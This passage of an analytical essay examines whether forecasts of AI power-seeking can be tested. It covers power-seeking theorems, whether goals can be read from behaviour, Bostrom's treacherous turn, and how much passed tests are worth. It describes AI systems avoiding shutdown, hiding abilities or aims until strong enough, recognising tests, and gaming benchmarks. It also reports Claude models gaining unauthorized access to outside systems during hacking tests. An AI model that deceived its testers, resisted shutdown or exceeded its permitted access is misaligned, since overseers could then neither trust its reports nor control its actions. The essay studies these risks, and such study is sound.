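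If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. If it is wrong, presumably because a sensible agent would see that the sixteen states are much alike, then the number of states on each side of a choice doesn't determine what agents will do. The ways of staying active in the real world do seem to differ far more than the ways of counting sheep, but a defender who makes this reply assumes that the agent cares about those differences, and the theorem was supposed to work without such assumptions.

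An agent that avoids shutdown also won't necessarily disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they say they don't yet formally understand when or why power-seeking agents disempower others. Thorstad objects that shutdown avoidance mainly explains why people would struggle to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them. An agent could also gain power in the theorem's sense and use it to save the whales.

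One agent's power doesn't have to reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that whoever suggests a topping will get it, so each has complete power over the pizza. He adds that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, which is the situation that people worried about AI have in mind.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) also examines an earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, that deals with resources directly. The model divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources between them. The agent is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if it can use the resources better elsewhere. This would be terrible for anyone living in that region, but it happens only because the model assumes that the agent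 doesn't care what happens there. Thorstad objects that such models take almost no account of the people who design AI systems, and so show at most that designers should use some judgement.

### What random desires predict

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a carelessly designed superintelligence would have random desires, and asks what it would do if it were perfectly rational. Gallow concludes that in a single choice between two acts, it is always equally likely to prefer either one, even when one act preserves its life and the other ends it.

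Gallow does find that, in more complicated choices, such an agent tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to favour choices that lead to further choices. To see why the last tendency arises, suppose someone offers the agent a different prize on each of five days, and taking one ends the game. It will take the first prize only if it wants that prize more than any of the other four. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it waits with a probability of four in five, as in the hallway.

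An agent that favors keeping its options open may risk its own survival to do so. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the series of choices, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, the agent is much more likely to play, because playing may lead to more choices. Killing all humans might also leave an agent with fewer choices to make, since other agents force it to make decisions.

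These tendencies may also be slight. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't likely to pick either. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses among three acts, and the one that leaves least to chance has about a 38 percent chance of being chosen. Seeing the agent choose it favors this prediction over the theory that each act has a one-in-three chance, but by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.14. Gallow also proves that in a choice among three acts, each has at least a 25 percent chance of being chosen, so assuming random desires never rules out an act.

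Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible of the means on Bostrom's list. But in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

One defence of the thesis against Gallow, *The Veto Variable* (2026), treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever its goals. The paper derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about the agent's persistence. It assigns no probabilities to goals, so it avoids Gallow's doubts about how to choose those probabilities. But it concedes that the size of the incentive is an open question. An incentive too weak to change any decision would still fit the result, so the result by itself doesn't forbid any behaviour.

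Tarsney also assumes random goals, but he assumes less about how they are drawn. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a situation that offers everything an alternative does, plus something more. If the situation expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. A single refusal by an agent that met his premises would count heavily against this second prediction, but real choices nearly always close off some possibilities, so the prediction rarely applies to them.

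When they do, a forecaster may be unable to rank the options without knowing the agent's goals, as with the bank and the laboratory. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can eliminate one and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise the chance of one to a half and leave the others at a sixth each. If it dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest, it does better to eliminate that outcome, because raising the chance of another would leave a one-in-six risk. If it wants only one outcome, it does better to raise that outcome's chance to a half, because eliminating another would raise it only to a third.

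Bales and colleagues argue that the goals that matter are those future systems will actually have, which people's intentions and training methods will probably constrain. Instrumental convergence could therefore be true of most possible goals but irrelevant to real ones. Gallow's negative results could be irrelevant for the same reason.

### Agents with a training history

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to bring training into the argument. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, and that the agent's behaviour in training is the best way to achieve it. Usually many goals are consistent with the same behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, for example, a program learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so its goal could have been to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers put the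 coin elsewhere, the program ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state visited in training. Its behaviour in training doesn't depend on how it values the new states, so shuffling those values produces other goals that still fit the training. If the agent is patient enough and can reach n states that it could keep revisiting, at least n out of every n + 1 of these goals favour avoiding shutdown. With four such states, that is again at least four in five.

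Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for research into how likely each is to hold. One is that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit the training. The assumptions produce a forecast that researchers could test now in simple simulated worlds. They could train many agents separately, offer each a new choice between shutdown and four lasting alternatives, and count how many avoid shutdown. If nine in ten accepted shutdown, at least one of the assumptions would be false for those agents.

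That assumption looks doubtful even in CoinRun. When the coin moved, the program kept doing what it had done before rather than acquiring an arbitrary goal. An agent that had accepted shutdown in thousands of familiar situations might also accept it in an unfamiliar one, but the theorem does not account for that history. CoinRun is only partly reassuring, though, because the goal that carried over was not the one the developers wanted.

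*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It considers "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that a change of goal can redirect, as a new passenger can redirect a taxi but not a tram. If most of a city's addresses are north of the river, most possible requests would take the taxi north. Turner and Tadepalli show that many kinds of decision-making, some far from optimal, favour keeping options open for a similar reason. But predicting where the taxi will go tonight also requires knowing which passengers are likely to hail it.

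Turner now considers the original theorem's focus on optimal agents misleading. He told an earlier critic that ignoring this objection had been a serious error, though he still thinks the theorems show something interesting. More recently he has argued that instrumental convergence always depends on an AI's "psychology", meaning anything that affects how it chooses its next action.

### Many goals or many plans

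Turner made that argument in response to people who think the danger comes from difficult tasks themselves. On their view, most plans that would achieve something like a major scientific advance involve dangerous behaviour, whatever kind of AI carries them out. Turner calls this "success-conditioned convergence". It concerns different plans for one goal, whereas instrumental convergence concerns the means that agents would use for different goals.

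Suppose a hundred plans would cure a disease within a year, and ninety of them involve seizing other people's laboratories. Most successful plans for this goal are then dangerous, but agents with other goals may have no use for laboratories. A little money, on the other hand, might help with nearly every goal, even if each goal could be achieved in many harmless ways.

Turner objects that counting plans doesn't show which plan an AI will choose. Suppose the best plan that seizes laboratories has an 80 percent chance of success and the best harmless plan has 60 percent. An AI that considers only success will seize the laboratories, but one that refuses to steal will accept the lower chance. AI researchers call the 20 percentage points lost by behaving safely an alignment tax. Turner argues that the size of this loss depends on the world, but whether an AI accepts it depends on how the AI chooses.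 He allows that if no harmless plan can succeed, the danger does come from attempting the task.

One reader answered with a comparison to gas. When someone closes a partition between two containers, some gas almost always remains on each side, because very few arrangements of the molecules put nearly all of them on one side. This is a good explanation even though a device could in principle sort the molecules. The reader suggested that, similarly, if most programs capable of some great feat would kill humanity, that might explain why a particular attempt at the feat went badly. The reader was unsure whether the comparison holds, because collisions shuffle the gas molecules, but developers don't pick programs at random.

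Yudkowsky's claim that no AI will end the dangerous period without dangerous planning is closer to success-conditioned convergence than to Bostrom's thesis, but it forbids more. A single AI that ended the period without such planning would refute his claim, while a defender of "most successful plans are dangerous" could call that AI an exception.

### Weak premises and strong conclusions

Gallow accuses the thesis's defenders of using a "motte-and-bailey", the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The word "incentive" makes this easy. When people say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources, they may mean that the AI would benefit from having them or that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. The first meaning is easier to defend, but only the second helps predict what the AI will do.

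Some defenders make this leap. Bostrom uses the word "implying" in his definition to move from usefulness to likely pursuit. Thorstad notes that several later definitions, including that of Bales and colleagues, state only Goal Realization. Turner and colleagues move quickly from shutdown avoidance to gathering resources at others' expense, although they call this a conjecture.

Others argue for each step separately. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that AIs pursuing "problematic objectives" will by default have incentives to seek power, but acknowledges that training them not to seek it might not be very hard. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, gives separate arguments that many goals reward power-seeking, that training would reinforce such goals, and that misaligned AIs could gain control.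 It describes the idea that such AIs could threaten humanity as speculation. Any of these steps may be wrong, but neither paper presents a weak claim as a strong one.

Tarsney observes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He is right, but a 50 percent forecast about a single agent is compatible with anything that agent does, so it can justify precautions and still be nearly impossible to test.

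*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of a language model, concludes that the philosophers' criticisms do not remove the safety concern but "change the empirical burden". That burden depends on the version of the thesis. The table assumes that a defender has said beforehand how many count as "most" and which goals, agents or plans the claim covers.

| Version | What would contradict it | Can anyone observe this today? |
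|---|---|---|
| Power, defined as the ability to get what one wants at no cost, is useful | Nothing, because it is true by definition | No |
| Goal Realization | Extra resources fail to help agents with most of a representative set of goals | Yes, by giving present systems many tasks with and without extra resources |
| The theorem of Turner and colleagues | No observation; only a mistake in the proof would undermine it | No |
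| The forecast for trained agents based on Krakovna and Kramar | Most separately trained agents accept shutdown in a new situation | Yes, in simple simulated worlds |
| Goal Pursuit | Most agents of the stated kind turn down cheap chances to gain resources or avoid shutdown | Yes for present systems, but not for superintelligent ones |
| Success-conditioned convergence | Most plans that would achieve a stated hard goal are harmless | Only for goals whose successful plans people can already identify and check |
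| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Most agents able to disempower humanity choose not to | No, and a test could be fatal if the claim is true |

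## Whether any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of a goal

A defender who predicts that most agents with a certain kind of goal will seek resources needs a way to tell which agents have such goals. If an observer can find a goal to fit anything an agent does, an AI that turns down resources can be said to have had a different kind of goal, and it doesn't count against the prediction. This is the strictest form of the unfalsifiability charge, and it rests on a very short proof.

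### A goal for every history

Suppose a robot chooses between left and right four times, which allows sixteen possible histories, and it goes left, left, right, left. These choices maximize a utility function that gives 1 to that history and 0 to the other fifteen. If the robot had gone right four times, it would have maximized a function that gives 1 to four rights and 0 to everything else. Every history has such a function, so the claim that the robot maximizes some utility function rules out none of the sixteen.

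Watching the first three choices doesn't help to predict the fourth, because one utility function that fits them assigns 1 to the history that continues with left, and another assigns 1 to the history that continues with right. An observer who picks between these functions after seeing the fourth choice hasn't predicted it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a construction like this in 2018 against an argument that goes back to Yudkowsky. An agent's preferences are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Agents that break the axioms can end up paying for nothing. Yudkowsky argued that strong enough optimization would eliminate any such mistake that people could spot, so powerful AIs should look to us like expected utility maximizers. From this, many readers concluded that powerful AIs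 will pursue goals in the way that makes instrumental convergence worrying.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, reduces his objection to two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal. So maximizing a utility function doesn't show that a system has a goal in the ordinary sense. One of Shah's examples was a robot that only twitches. The reply accepts the argument as technically sound, but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

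Shah's objection weakens the argument for power-seeking more than its testability. If functions that can be made to fit any behaviour count as goals, every agent has a goal, but we have no reason to expect most goals to favour power, since some goal favours each thing an agent could do. If they don't count, most goals may favour power, but defenders of the argument must show that AIs will have goals in this narrower sense. They can't use the broad sense to show that AIs have goals and then the narrow sense to show that those goals probably favour power.

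### Travelling in a circle

Ngo largely sided with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He considers an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent has spent $150 to end up where it started, which seems clearly incoherent if it cares about which city it is in. But the same behaviour is coherent if the agent likes travelling in circles.

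Ngo therefore distinguishes goals about the state of the world at a single moment from goals about its whole history. If goals may concern whole histories, any behaviour can be coherent. Yudkowsky evidently had states in mind, but Ngo knows of no theorem that requires an agent to care about states, and he points out that people often don't. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the world at the end of that time may contain no record of whether this happened.

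Even goals about states can excuse the traveller. The agent that returns to San Francisco is slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip, so strictly speaking it has reached a new state. Ngo compares this to a person who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. Most people would call that inconsistent, although having an ice cream is technically different from having one and remembering that you refused it. They ignore the difference because they have a sense of which details matter. Nothing in the axioms obliges an AI to ignore the same details. (Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by the broad thrust.)

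### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem remains even if an observer rejects the all-fitting function for merely copying out the behaviour and prefers a simpler explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann were interested in how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. Because people make mistakes, the machine has to infer both a person's reward function and what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation, and the planner, which contains all the person's skill and bias, turns the reward function into behaviour. The machine observes only the behaviour, and any reward function can be matched with any behaviour by choosing a suitable planner.

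If an AI copies itself to another computer just before a scheduled shutdown, its goal may be to keep running, and it may plan well. Its goal may instead be to get shut down, with a planner that always picks the opposite of what would help. Or it may have no goal, and a planner that produces these actions whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation that the AI wants nothing is among the simplest, even though a goal often seems to summarize behaviour briefly. Suppose the shortest description of the AI's behaviour is "whatever a good planner would do to keep running". An observer can use those words only to specify the behaviour,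 and then add that the AI wants nothing.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any explanation could be short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the silly ones. Part of their evidence is that human biases are irregular. In one experiment, thinking of an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine.

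Observing more behaviour would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Such an observer could predict everything the person did without mentioning goals. But people who forecast AI behaviour have seen an AI in only some situations, and they hope to use its goal to predict what it will do in others. An explanation that only copies past behaviour can't help them do that.

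Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what someone is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't learn these from behaviour alone. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants. The rationality principle, which Popper kept despite finding it almost empty, is one such assumption because it concerns the planner.

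### A shopper who fits no goal

Economists had the same problem when they studied shoppers. If the only evidence of what people want is what they buy, the claim that they buy what they most want can't be proved false. In 1938 Paul Samuelson began to work out how purchases could contradict the claim, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat proved exactly which records of purchases do. Both had to restrict what shoppers may want. The usual restriction is that a shopper prefers more of any good to less.

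Suppose a shop sells apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 1, and a buyer takes two apples for 4, although two pears would have cost only 2. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the same buyer takes two pears for 4, although two apples would have cost only 2.

On Monday the buyer could have spent the same 4 on (1,2). That is (0,2) plus an apple, so a buyer who prefers more to less must value it above (0,2). The buyer chose (2,0) instead, so they must value (2,0) at least as highly as (1,2), and therefore more than (0,2). On Tuesday the buyer chose (0,2) but could have had (2,1), which is (2,0) plus a pear, so by the same reasoning they must value (0,2) more than (2,0). No utility function that rises with each extra fruit can fit both choices.

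Afriat's theorem applies to any finite record of purchases. A buyer who chooses one bundle when another costs the same or less reveals a preference for the chosen bundle, and the preference is strict if the other bundle costs less. Afriat proved that some utility function that assigns higher utility to larger bundles fits the record, unless a chain of these preferences leads from a bundle back to itself and includes a strict preference. The Monday and Tuesday purchases form such a chain with two links.

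Without the restriction, it is easy to find a function that fits the buyer's choices on both days. One such function gives 1 to (2,0) and (0,2) and 0 to every other bundle, and another gives every bundle the same value. Someone could also treat Monday's apples and Tuesday's as different goods, much as Ngo's traveller returns to a slightly different San Francisco. So the test also requires the observer to decide in advance which goods count as the same, and to assume that the buyer's tastes haven't changed overnight.

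Even then, two visits to the shop rule out little. Suppose that the fruit can be cut into pieces and that each day the buyer spends exactly 4 on a random mixture, with every mixture at that price equally likely. The two choices conflict only if the buyer takes more than one and a third apples on Monday and more than one and a third pears on Tuesday. Each has a probability of one in three, so only one random shopper in nine would choose inconsistently. More visits at different prices would reveal more of the random shoppers as inconsistent. But if prices stayed the same and only the buyer's budget changed, no number of visits could show that a shopper was inconsistent. The claim that a shopper has a consistent goal can therefore be tested only when the available choices could reveal an inconsistency.

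### Which goals count for an AI

Thorstad quotes a version of instrumental convergence from Ngo and Adam Bales, in which goals like survival and resource acquisition help with "almost any final goal". This is stronger than Bostrom's earlier claim, which was about a wide range of goals. Whether the stronger claim is true depends on what counts as a goal. Defenders usually count only goals about how things turn out, and leave aside goals about what the agent does on the way.

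An example shows how much this restriction matters. Suppose a robot first decides whether to disconnect its motors. Its computer then issues two commands, each either left or right, whether or not the motors are connected. If the motors are connected, the four possible sequences of commands take the robot to four different places. Otherwise it stays where it is, which is a fifth place. If the robot's goal is about where it ends up, and each of the five places is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep its motors connected in four cases out of five. The theorem about most reward functions rests on the same counting.

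Now suppose the goal is about the sequence of commands, including the decision about the motors. Four of the eight possible sequences begin with disconnecting the motors, and the robot's favourite is equally likely to be any of the eight, so only half of these goals favour staying connected. If goals can be about anything, the claim that almost any goal favours keeping power is therefore false in this example, rather than unfalsifiable.

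Tarsney adopts the usual restriction by letting his random agents care only about final outcomes. He also excludes agents that value all outcomes equally, because they effectively have no goals. This serves the same purpose as assuming that shoppers prefer more to less, since an agent that is indifferent to everything could make any choice. Among the remaining agents, Tarsney finds partial support for the idea that survival is a convergent goal. A destroyed agent can do nothing, and a surviving agent could get the same result by choosing not to act, so survival makes available every outcome that destruction does and usually more.

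Tarsney says that this takes "a modicum of idealization", and it does depend on treating being shut down and sitting idle as the same outcome. An AI that wants to obey an order to shut down cares about that difference. Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. He accepts that no choice would be certain if agents could have such aversions, but suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should think an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. That is reasonable without such knowledge, but developers who train an AI to stay within its permissions are trying to make the aversion more likely, and how well they succeed depends on the training.

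Ngo objected that limiting goals to world-states excludes goals that people really have. Some of these would still give an agent reason to seek power. A writer who wants readers every year for a thousand years, for example, could use money. The goals that cause trouble for the thesis are about the agent's own conduct, such as never taking what it hasn't been given. Such goals aren't unusual, since Ngo notes that almost everyone relies to some extent on moral views that concern more than results.

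Another way to narrow the class is to consider only the goals that capable AIs are likely to end up with. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence still pushes AIs towards consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Other defenders argue that if developers grade an AI on results, training will eliminate a preference for going round in circles. This is a good answer to the function that fits any behaviour, and it adds testable content, because researchers can check what a company rewards and what its AIs then do. But the argument now depends on how people train AIs. Shah's point was that it needs a premise like this, and he did not deny that people would build goal-directed AIs.

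Soares has endorsed a condition for dangerous AI that doesn't use utility functions. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, he agrees that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful enough to disempower humans, aims at things like controlling resources and avoiding being turned off (perhaps only as a side effect of another aim), and doesn't reliably avoid obviously unintended actions. The discussion notes that this condition is weaker than requiring the AI to maximize a fairly simple utility function of world-states. The condition may describe a dangerous AI well, but it assumes that the AI aims at resources, which instrumental convergence was supposed to give a reason to expect.

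The phrase "almost any goal" is most accurate for agents with a chance at absolute power, for whom Tarsney found the thesis most predictive. Even these agents may not seek absolute power if the attempt has serious drawbacks or they expect to do nearly as well without it. For ordinary amounts of power, or for agents that also care how they act, a defender of the thesis has to limit the claim to almost any goal of a particular kind and describe that kind.

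### Settling the goal before the test

One version of Shah's robot has motors driven by a random number generator, while another is trying to twitch as many times as possible over the next century. The two might look the same in a film of an ordinary afternoon, but only the second has a reason to protect its power supply. If neither resists being unplugged, a defender of the thesis who then decides that both must have been random is choosing the goal to fit the result. The defender can't do this if they had already read the second robot's program and found a routine that ranks plans by how many twitches they should produce. Somebody can check the remaining explanations, such as that the robot didn't know about the plug.

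Nobody can yet easily read a language model's goals from its program, but researchers can infer them from its behaviour, provided they leave out the behaviour they are trying to predict. Suppose a company has an AI that schedules deliveries, and in a hundred varied trials it nearly always picks the option that gets more parcels delivered on time. The researchers also tell it to obtain extra computing time, to make sure that it knows how, which is a check on what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. Then they give it chances to obtain computing time that would improve its schedules, without telling it to. If it ignores most of these chances, that counts against the prediction that it will seek resources for its goal. A defender of the prediction can reply that the AI never had the goal of delivering parcels on time, but would then have to explain why it nearly always chose the option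 that did so in the trials.

A defender of instrumental convergence who can't establish the goal of any particular AI can still make a forecast about a class, such as AIs that developers have trained by grading the results of long tasks. People must be able to tell which AIs belong to the class without checking which ones seek power. The defender then can't exclude an AI that fits the description but passes up extra computing time.

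## Whether harmless behaviour counts against the forecast

A defender who has specified in advance which AIs the forecast covers can't exclude one of them for passing up extra computing time, but can still say that it was biding its time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named this possibility the treacherous turn. An AI whose goals its makers would reject may realize that they will keep it confined as long as they distrust it. It therefore behaves well until it "is strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual".

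Bostrom argued that a dangerous AI may show restraint at first. This follows from instrumental convergence, since an agent that wants power later has a reason to keep people's trust now. He published the argument years before anyone could test a chatbot for power-seeking, so he did not invent it to excuse a failed prediction. But a dangerous AI's restraint would look just like the conduct of a harmless one.

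Bostrom thought that an AI might hide its abilities as well as its aims, by deliberately failing the harder tests. It might even invite its own destruction, if it expected the programmers to replace it with another AI with a similar utility function. On this account, a far-sighted AI might accept shutdown to advance its goal, even though accepting shutdown is about the clearest way an AI could contradict a forecast of self-preservation.

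### God, suffering and superintelligence

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares the treacherous turn to an argument about God. Some atheists reason that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would permit suffering only where a greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that its pain seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and that this counts against God's existence. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little about good and evil to make that inference, because suffering that looks pointless to us may be necessary for reasons we can't grasp.

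Critics of AI forecasts make a similar inference when they propose testing an AI many times in a controlled setting and releasing it if it always seems benevolent. Bostrom objects that a superintelligence could be pursuing a longer-term plan than its testers can follow. Danaher wondered whether any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom, and found no obvious answer in Bostrom's book.

Such doubts tend to spread to other judgements. Critics of sceptical theism say that a theist who accepts it and finds an injured child tied to a tree can't know whether rescuing the child would prevent some greater good. Danaher sees a similar problem for AI. If AIs can hide their abilities, one of them may already be doing so, and he asks whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might be hiding its abilities until the right time to act.

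He suggests two opposite conclusions that might follow from this and does not choose between them. One is that the treacherous turn is absurd, like David Hume's doubt that past sunrises give us any reason to expect another, a doubt that everyone rightly ignores in daily life. The other is that Bostrom isn't worried enough, and that people should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already turned.

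The comparison with Hume is weak. Hume's doubt applies to every prediction from experience, whereas Bostrom gives a reason to distrust one kind of evidence. An AI, unlike the sun, could gain by behaving well until people trust it. Discounting such behaviour is no more absurd than discounting the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen on the day of an announced inspection. But the case for shutting down all research is also weak if it assumes that we learn nothing from tests because they can't prove an AI safe.

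The philosopher Rob Lovering, one of the critics Danaher cites, argues that sceptical theism undermines the arguments for God too, because each of them relies on some claim about what God would do. A similar problem limits the use of the treacherous turn. Someone who says that a superintelligence's reasons are wholly beyond human understanding can't also predict that it will want resources. Bostrom avoids this problem as long as he gives the AI an ordinary reason to hide its aims. But such a reason applies only under conditions that people can check. The AI must have goals that reach beyond the test, know that people are judging it, and be able to keep up the pretence.

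### The coworker's cookies

Barnett and colleagues compare a friendly AI to a coworker who shares homemade cookies. They point out that the coworker could be trying to poison everyone, and that most possible goals involving shared cookies are not generous. They think the poisoning theory is implausible because nobody has specific evidence for it, and they think the same of theories that AI is secretly malicious.

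They are right about the coworker, but the cookies have little to do with it. Suppose one coworker in ten million is a poisoner, every poisoner brings cookies, and one in twenty of the other coworkers brings some too. Bringing cookies then makes a coworker twenty times as likely to be a poisoner, but the chance is still only about one in 500,000. People eat the cookies because they have learned from long experience with other people that poisoners are extremely rare.

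The dispute is about how rare dangerous goals are among AIs. Barnett and colleagues start from a low probability, while Yudkowsky and Soares start from a high one because of how they think training works. The analogy relies on the low figure without supporting it.

Most coworkers, unlike chatbots, have also had no training to seem friendly. If an office fired everyone who didn't bring cookies, bringing them would be weak evidence of generosity, but it wouldn't be a sign of malice either. Danaher mentions a different reason to suspect AIs more than human friends, which is that a superintelligence could keep up a deception for much longer. This would make bad goals harder to detect, but it doesn't make them more likely.

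### What a passed test is worth

Suppose people think a new system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. They give it a test that a safe system passes 99 percent of the time and a dangerous one 90 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 would be safe, and 891 of those would pass. Of the 100 dangerous ones, 90 would pass. So 90 of the 981 systems that pass would be dangerous, and a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 9.2 percent. Nineteen systems would fail, ten of them dangerous, so a failure raises the chance to about 53 percent.

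The table keeps the safe system's pass rate at 99 percent and varies the dangerous system's.

| Chance that a dangerous system passes | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 10.1% | 0% |

If dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, the test is useless. If dangerous systems always pass, we still learn almost nothing from a pass, but a failure would prove that the system was safe, because only safe systems would fail.

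Anyone who cites an AI's failures as a sign of danger must reject the last row. Yudkowsky and Soares cite six such cases, so they must think that dangerous systems misbehave more often than safe ones. Dangerous systems must then pass less often, so every pass lowers the probability of danger at least slightly. More generally, the probabilities of danger after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is, must average out to the starting probability. In the 90 percent row, a 98.1 percent chance of falling to 9.2 percent and a 1.9 percent chance of rising to 53 percent average out to 10 percent. So someone who expects to become more worried whatever the result should be more worried already.

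The arithmetic also supports part of what Yudkowsky and Soares say. In that row, each failure multiplies the odds of danger by ten and each pass divides them by only 1.1, so it takes about 24 independent passes to cancel one failure. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably give a few failures more weight than a lot of helpful behaviour, provided they count that behaviour too.

A defender might answer that weak dangerous systems fail the test and strong ones always pass, so failures support the forecast and a strong system's passes aren't evidence either way. This is consistent, but it works only if somebody measures the system's strength independently of the test result. When nobody knows whether a system is weak or strong, the expected pass rate for a dangerous system is an average of the rates for weak and strong ones, and if a failure would count for the forecast, a pass counts against it.

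### A million harmless conversations

Barnett and colleagues treat the millions of harmless conversations people have with AI every day as direct evidence. If each were an independent test like the one with the 90 percent pass rate, a hundred of them would reduce a 10 percent chance of danger to less than one in 100,000, and a million would make us absurdly certain.

Most conversations don't test the forecast. An AI that converts ounces to grams has no opportunity to gain power, so a dangerous system would give the same answer as a safe one. Harmless behaviour counts against the forecast only when a dangerous system would have had something to gain from causing harm.

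The results of a million conversations with one model are also related, like one coworker's answers to a million questions. Suppose that every system either passes all tests of a certain kind or fails all of them, and that 99 percent of safe systems and 90 percent of dangerous ones pass. One pass lowers the probability of danger from 10 percent to 9.2 percent. The next 999,999 passes don't change it, because the first pass guarantees them. Real systems presumably fall between this extreme and full independence, so one new kind of test may provide more evidence than another thousand tests of the old kind.

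A large total can hide failures that are concentrated in one setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. That is about one such failure per 120 million records, but all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. In those tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Hundreds of millions of records from other settings would have given no warning of these incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed one of the four because it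 overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access.

### Models that recognize a test

An AI can behave well only for its testers if it can tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a dangerous system that doesn't recognize a test passes it half the time, so that a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10 percent to 5.3 percent. Now suppose the system recognizes the test four times in five and always passes when it does. It will then pass 90 percent of the time, and a pass will lower the chance of danger only to 9.2 percent.

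METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, raised this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour that developers don't want. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Because the assessment missed some misbehaviour, its failure to find any elsewhere is less reassuring.

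METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low, though not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable to count this harmless behaviour as evidence, because ordinary use includes many situations that nobody designed as a test. However, a few weeks of harmless behaviour would be less reassuring if a system could wait for years before misbehaving.

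A model can also learn to pass tests without planning to deceive anyone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. If it has, safe and dangerous models will both score well. Cotra also finds the companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, so the complaint about unfalsifiable forecasts can also apply to reassuring claims.

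People can explain failures away as easily as passes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. He says the company wrote to Congress that the hacking incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. A model that mistakes real computers for part of an exercise may well attack them because it thinks the exercise requires it. But if a company blamed the test for every failure and credited the model's good character for every pass, no result could refute its view.

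### Evidence that concealment can't easily explain

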